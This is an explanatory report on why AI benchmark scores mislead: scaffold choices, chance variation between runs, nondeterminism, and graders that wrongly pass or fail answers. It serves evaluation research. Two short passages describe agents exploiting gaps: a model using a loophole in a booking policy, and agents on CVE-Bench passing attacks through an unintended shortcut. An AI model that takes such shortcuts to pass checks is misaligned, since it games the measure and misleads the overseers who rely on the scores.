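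Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for the tailored approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products run them that way. On this view, the official test measured the model under conditions that it wasn't built for and that customers rarely meet.

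ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a way to compare companies' models on equal terms. The scaffold supplies everything needed to solve a game but leaves the model to decide what to write down, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The foundation treats a model's performance with its developer's own features as a separate question, and now reports both results with labels.

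It is less clear whether the terms were equal. According to The Decoder, the dispute is over whether ARC Prize used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had, which would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

The opposite problem is that tailoring has no obvious stopping point. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) presents a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan its moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% on the same public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Part of that gain may come from the scoring procedure, because if a game scores below 80, Schema reruns it at a higher level of effort and keeps the better result.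 Schema's designers also supplied a strategy for this kind of game, which the model would otherwise have had to find for itself. OpenAI's two settings contain no such strategy, and developers can switch them on for any long task, so they seem a fairer addition to a test of the model.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out how much the best systems can do. The second purpose matters most when evaluators check whether a model has a dangerous ability, because a poor scaffold could hide it. On one of Anthropic's internal tasks, for example, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result.

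Comparing the two kinds of result is harder to defend. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize's table of results lists that score in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a huge improvement.

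### When changing the scaffold makes little difference

An agent's results vary even between identical runs, and most studies comparing scaffolds ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, then reran many of the combinations unchanged as a control. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with many tools and long prompts. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line.

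For each pair of runs on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. Rerunning the same model and scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, or about 6 of the 45. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. This supports the earlier finding by Shi and colleagues that the model matters more than the scaffold. Each of the three scaffolds had the highest pass rate on two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for the highest on the remaining model.

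Equal rates of change don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because so many results change by chance that a small advantage could be missed. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 445 in all. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, one for each model and pair of scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence. A real difference of 2 or 3 points could still have gone undetected for any one model.

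The results also show no clear advantage from running a model in its own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Anthropic's Claude Code, against 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of each, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One DeepSeek model also did no better with DeepSeek's own scaffold.

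Liu and Han found some large effects, but these depended on the model. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. The likely reason is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode trials that ended at the limit, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, which fits the explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

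Some of the bigger differences in other studies may come from how evaluators connected the scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five scaffolds. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal connecting software and 73.4% with the full version. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports a similar problem from running the model Kimi-K3 in five scaffolds. Several of them started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agents hit import errors and wasted effort on retries.

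The small differences in Liu and Han's study are compatible with the enormous ones on ARC-AGI-3. All three scaffolds in the study let an agent build on its earlier work, and a coding agent that forgets something can usually reread the files. An agent playing an unfamiliar game may have no way to recover the reasoning behind its earlier moves once that reasoning is lost. Scaffolds probably matter most when one of them leaves the model without something it needs, such as its own reasoning or the chance to finish a long reply, and much less when all of them are mature products.

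Liu and Han's three scaffolds also differed in cost, and the differences again depended on the model. On the hard tasks, Claude Code was the most expensive scaffold with GLM-5.3-Flash, mini-SWE-agent with HY4-Preview, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The gap in cost was under 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and largest for GLM-5.3-Flash, where Claude Code cost three to four times as much per trial as OpenCode. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to tell from chance. A cap on spending per trial could turn a difference in cost into a difference in score, because the agent in the more expensive scaffold would reach the cap with less of its work done.

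## How much of a difference between two scores is chance?

When Liu and Han reran the same coding agents on the same tasks, a median of 13% of the outcomes changed. Two scores can therefore differ even when the model and the test are the same. This chance error shrinks as evaluators add tasks and trials. Systematic error doesn't, because it shifts every run's score in the same direction. If a tight memory limit turns 5 passes in every 100 trials into failures, the score will be about 5 points too low no matter how many runs are averaged.

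The usual measure of chance error is the standard error. For a pass rate p on n unrelated tasks, with one trial each, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent passes 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. If a model answers 77% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the standard error is 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5% for the agent and from 71% to 83% for the model. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

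*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, Anthropic, 2024) explains that this formula treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. Chance then affects both which questions end up in the test and how the model answers them. In practice, benchmark authors don't draw their tasks at random, and may deliberately choose hard ones. So the standard error is at best a guide to how far the score might move on another set of tasks chosen in the same way.

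### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once. A alone solves 30, B alone solves 20, and they get the same result on the other 450. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. If both pass rates are near 80% and an analyst treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

This overstates the error, because the agents faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this. It gives each task +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they agreed, and then finds the standard error of the average:

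√(((30 + 20) / 500 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

The smaller error requires nothing extra, but A's lead could still be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points and so includes zero. A would have to win about 32 of the 50 disagreements for its lead to be statistically significant by the usual test.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks with one trial per task, the paired standard error of a difference in scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two agents near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which corresponds to different results on about 80 tasks. So a lead of up to 3.5 points could easily be chance.

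A paired comparison needs both models' results on every task, which a leaderboard of overall scores doesn't provide. Miller asks evaluators to publish the difference between two models, its standard error and the correlation between their results. In an invented example, one model leads by about 3 points on two tests and the other leads by 2.5 points on a third. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant, because the third test has 5,000 questions.

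### Questions that come in groups

The basic formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it. The test therefore provides less independent evidence than 9,622 unrelated questions would.

Miller brought a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language-model tests. It takes every pair of questions in the same group, multiplies the two scores' distances from the average, and adds the products to the usual variance:

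clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), over all pairs i ≠ j in the same group

If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products cancel out and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. With real results from Anthropic's models, the correction had these effects:

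| Test | What the questions share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | A problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The ordinary formula for the standard error treats these 2,500 questions as independent. If a model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the 2,500 questions would give only as much information as 250, and the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the formula's result. It was actually 1.9 times as large, so the translations add some information. On DROP, the ordinary formula gives a third of the true standard error.

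Overlooking groups is only one way to understate the error. Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### How much identical runs of an agent differ

Most papers about agents run each task once and report the share that passed. To find out how far a single run can mislead, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used two temperatures, the one recommended for each model and zero, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which makes 60,000 trials. Within a combination, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs:

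| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

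These deviations don't reflect the role of chance in which tasks were chosen for the benchmark, because every run used the same 500 tasks. For Devstral-2's score of 63.5%, the basic formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, twice the deviation between runs.

Much of the variation seems to come from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

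At temperature zero, the deviation between runs didn't fall for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and it rose for four. A model at that setting always chooses its most probable next token, so identical runs should produce identical text. The setting also changed what the test measured, as DeepSWE-preview's score dropped by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

Miller had already warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, a third of the variance comes from differences between questions and two thirds from the model's changing answers, which repeated trials can average away. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is the same, but it all comes from differences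 between questions, so repeating the test no longer reduces it.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model does a huge number of such additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which ranks higher, and all the text that follows may change.

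*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, names changes in batch size as the main cause of nondeterminism, where the same input produces different outputs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) for adding numbers in an unpredictable order, depending on which of their parallel parts finished first, but repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU produces exactly the same result each time.

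Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With new code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new code.

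Scores also depend on the hardware and the precision of the arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations with the common 16-bit format BF16, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point. Much of the 9-point deviation is therefore due to the small number of problems on AIME, where each one is worth 3.3 points.

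Small differences between runs can grow over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

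Some variation that looks like rounding comes from a change in the prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different GPUs. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6%, which an evaluator could have blamed on the hardware. After holding the date constant, the team showed that the multiplications that make up most of a model's computation can give identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

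Fully repeatable runs help with debugging, because a changed answer means that something in the software or the model has changed. They are less useful for comparing models, because each run still records only one of the paths the model might have taken, and the next checkpoint will round its sums differently. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a normal temperature and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if only one run at temperature zero is feasible.

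### What repeated trials can fix

Repeating trials averages out the luck in a model's answers. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when scores have a standard deviation σ between runs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

With the median observed deviation of 1.5 points, confirming a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and confirming a 1-point difference takes 36. Methods that have an AI system improve an agent automatically need even more runs, because the result varies with each attempt at improvement. In nine papers on such methods, the median reported gain was 3.4 points. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that confirming a gain of that size on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 23 independent runs per method, and that confirming a gain of 1.2 points would take 181.

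More trials don't add tasks, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, based on 15 trials of each of the 89 tasks. Treating all 1,335 trials as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points, but the 15 trials of a task are related, like ten translations of one problem. With a single trial per task, the standard error would be 5.0 points. If a third of the variance came from the choice of tasks, as in the true-or-false example, 15 trials would reduce it to 3.1 points, and no number of trials could bring it below 2.9.

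Anthropic measured 64.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's own scaffold, using ten trials per task. On the same assumption, chance variation in the two models' answers alone gives the 0.7-point difference a standard error of about 1.7 points. So the scores don't show which model is better, even on these 89 tasks.

Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for counting only the variation between runs. That is enough for a lab that wants to know whether a new checkpoint behaves differently on a fixed set of tasks. But most leaderboard readers conclude that one model is better at command-line work in general, and they also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

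Pairing and repetition work best together, because pairing removes much of the error from the choice of tasks and repetition removes the error from variation in the answers. Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. With one trial per task and a paired comparison, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Even with both methods, small benchmarks can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, under plausible assumptions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

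Large differences between scores can persist despite all this noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, eight agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, yet the same agents came first, second and last every time. Every round used the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the order would hold on other tasks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) checked this for a ranking of eight models by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The ranking was based on how consistently the models extracted the structure of a prompt. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of the samples, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%.

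### Faults that every run shares

A standard error is calculated from the spread of the recorded results, so it doesn't account for faults that affect all of them in the same way. The memory settings that changed Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score by 6 points would have changed it in every batch, and a grader that rejects a correct answer will usually reject it in all 15 trials. Running more trials narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct these faults.

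Sarkar reviewed the study's own methods and found errors of this kind. Some prompts had been measured in more than one round, and two equally reasonable rules for choosing which results to keep gave overall figures 7 points apart. Sarkar had also concluded that one DeepSeek model was inaccessible because it returned no usable result in any of the 27 recorded attempts. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a 0% success rate, whatever caused the failures. Sarkar later withdrew the conclusion because the most likely cause was a time limit in the testing software. By then the provider had retired the model, so nobody could run the test again.

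## How often do graders mark right answers wrong and wrong answers right?

The three kinds of grader (code, models and people) tend to make different mistakes. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it checks only what its author thought to check. It can reject a correct solution that takes an unexpected form, or accept a wrong one because no test checks for its error. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. Using the loophole gave the customer a better result, but the attempt failed under the task's grading rules.

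A model can grade answers in any wording, but its grades may change from run to run, and it may be stricter or more lenient than an expert. Human judgment is usually the standard for checking code and model graders, though people are slow, expensive and often disagree. A "true" pass rate is therefore the rate according to a particular person or panel. When reviewers marked solutions for *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

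### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the share of attempts that are really correct. The false-fail rate f is the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate g is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then:

observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong (f) and 10% of wrong answers right (g). Model A, which answers 80% of questions correctly, scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%. Model B, which answers 70% correctly, scores 69.5%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 8.5 points because the errors multiply every gap by 1 − f − g, which is 0.85 here. The better model still scores higher as long as f and g are the same for both models and add up to less than 100%.

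But two models can have different error rates under the same grader. If Model B writes its answers in a format that the grader often misreads, its f might be 15%. Its measured score would then be 62.5%, and the gap would grow to 15.5 points. The old mathematics grader on the Open LLM Leaderboard had this effect on models that put their answers in boxes.

Whether a grader raises or lowers a score depends on how good the model is. If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong (f) and 10% of wrong answers right (g), a model that is right 20% of the time scores 27%, while a model that is always right scores 95%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is g / (f + g), which is 67% here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the grader overstates a model's accuracy below that point and understates it above.

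### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows f and g can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (observed pass rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

For Model A this gives (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders.

Estimating f and g requires a sample of answers that people have graded by hand. This adds chance error of its own. If r is the observed pass rate on n tasks, and people have labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, then:

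variance of the corrected score = [r(1 − r)/n + p²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − p)²g(1 − g)/m₀] / (1 − f − g)²

Suppose Model A attempts 500 tasks, and people label another 200 of its answers, finding 160 right and 40 wrong. The corrected score has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected one. Scoring the model on the 200 labeled answers alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the automatic grader adds no precision. With 5,000 tasks, the corrected score's standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the automatic grader becomes worthwhile.

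Even unlimited automatic grading doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as graders on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human votes alone. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Evaluators can save labour by measuring the error rates f and g on one model's answers and reusing them for other models, but the correction can then make comparisons between models less accurate. Correcting Model B's score of 62.5% with Model A's error rates gives 61.8%. The corrected gap between the two models is then 18.2 points, which is further from the true gap of 10 points than the uncorrected gap was.

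In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a real case in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, but appeared 12.7 points worse when Mistral Large graded the answers. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its value of 1 − f − g was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing 1 − f − g for every model compared, with its own confidence interval.

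### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench grades an agent's bug fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, so the tests may reject other valid fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

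OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details the description didn't specify. One task asks for pylint, a code-checking tool, to read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution without that function fails.
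- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour the description didn't ask for. One task from SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% for the whole benchmark. Choosing hard-to-pass problems also favours finding false fails over false passes, since lax tests make a problem easier to pass.

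OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. This makes the false-fail rate differ between models, because a model that has memorized the original fix may use the function name that the tests require.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later audited it too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times by inspecting the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks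 are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions can make a correct solution fail, while tests that cover too little let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of f or g.

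Datacurve, which makes a rival to SWE-Bench Pro called DeepSWE, tried to measure both benchmarks' error rates. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a model judge whether the fixes worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The 24% rate can't hold for the strongest models, because a perfect model would then score only 76%. These figures are weaker evidence than OpenAI's audit because the sample was small, the judging model can make mistakes, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result.

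Other benchmarks have similar faults. When Shi and colleagues selected hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. For example, a CRustBench task requires translating code into Rust, but its tests accept only one set of function signatures. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task repeatedly over many trials without a single success, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

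### Tests that accept wrong code

To find false passes, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, at about $1.60 per task, and ran them on the agents' fixes and the developers' own. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn must handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where the x and y values are both missing. An IBM agent passed it with code that raises an error when only one of them is missing.

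The team found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 fixes that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. After also repairing the software that reads the test logs, they had found a total of 169 wrong fixes on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. The corrections changed 11 of 45 places in the Verified ranking and 18 of 44 in the Lite ranking. On Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up, devlo, from 54.2% to 53.6%, so they tied for first place.

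The scores changed little, but the agents were so close together that the rankings changed. Amazon's agent lost 7 of its 275 passes. Assuming the tests rejected no correct fixes, it had failed 232 tasks and the tests had accepted 7 of those failures, so g was 3.0%, compared with 1.3% for devlo. Both figures are probably underestimates, since GPT-4o's tests won't have caught every wrong fix.

Other benchmarks have had far higher false-pass rates. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success. The reporting part covers how openly the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses.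 Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in reporting.

The clearest example is tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that only returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

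Zhu and colleagues found errors of similar size in other benchmarks. KernelBench asks for programs that run on graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or layout in memory, so they overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance instead. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

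Some of the checklist's remedies are simple, such as running a reference solution and investigating any task where agents do surprisingly well or badly. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, the team noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of attack because they could reach the target server directly, without making the attacked website contact it. Closing this shortcut reduced success rates by 10%.

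### Models as graders

Tests can't grade a piece of legal research, so Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, use a model. Lawyers wrote a list of criteria for each question, and an answer is correct only if it meets all of them and its cited sources check out. To choose the grader, the team had three attorneys and three models judge 341 criteria, drawn from 45 answers to 15 questions, and took the attorneys' majority verdict as the truth. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, includes a similar check of its grader. The published figures imply these error rates:

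| Grader | Agreement with people | f | g | True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 10% | 17% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 14% | 9% | 67.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 15% | 10% | 67.7% | 60.7% |
| Grader in *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | 15% | 3% | 72.0% | 62.1% |

High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate score. GPT-5.4 and Gemini agree with the attorneys equally often, but their pass rates are 5 points apart. The grader with the highest agreement has the largest error in its score, because nearly all its mistakes are false fails. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel, but that balance depends on the answers being graded. With the same f and g, a model that really met 90% of the criteria would appear to meet 82%.

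Each answer is graded on about nine criteria on average, so errors could add up. If GPT-5.4 rejected 10% of satisfied criteria at random, a fully correct answer with nine criteria would pass about 38% of the time. But GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on the overall grade for 86.7% of 45 answers, so its errors seem to cluster in a few answers, though the sample is small.

The attorneys agreed with one another on only 83.4% of criteria, and Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three models match or exceed this human baseline. The comparison favours the models, because they were compared with the majority vote of three attorneys, which is a steadier standard than one other attorney. The same figures imply that the average attorney agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria, although each attorney's own vote helped decide the majority. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design,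 makes a fairer comparison on 852 verdicts. Two people agreed with each other 89.6% of the time, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average.

A grader that agrees with people on one kind of material may not agree with them on another. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real workplaces, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for text had a rank correlation of 0.79 with people's scores. For visual work the correlation was −0.26, which on 24 items is compatible with no relationship. A second model's visual scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Claude's, so agreement between two model graders is poor evidence that either agrees with people. *BenGER* also found that its grader matched people less well on answers written by models than on answers written by humans, with the correlation for the correctness of the result falling from 0.76 to 0.62.

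A model's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers.

### The case for imperfect graders

Hand-grading everything is rarely practical. Testing 13 models on the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench requires about 50,000 verdicts on individual criteria. At one minute each, that is more than 800 hours of attorneys' time, and a lab would have to repeat the work for every checkpoint it tests.

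A fixed grader also applies the same rules to every model. If f and g are the same for two models, the main effect is to shrink the measured gap between them, and evaluators can compensate by using more tasks. When f is 5% and g is 10%, detecting a given true difference takes about 38% more tasks than with a perfect grader. Large changes can be detected even when the grader has serious faults. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Flawed tests that stayed the same can't explain a rise of that size, though some of it could come from models having learned the solutions.

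This defence is much weaker for a lead of 2 or 3 points between models from different companies, whose answers may differ in format and style. It also fails near the top of the scale, where grader errors may account for a large share of the remaining failures. For work at that level, OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but acknowledges that this takes far more resources.

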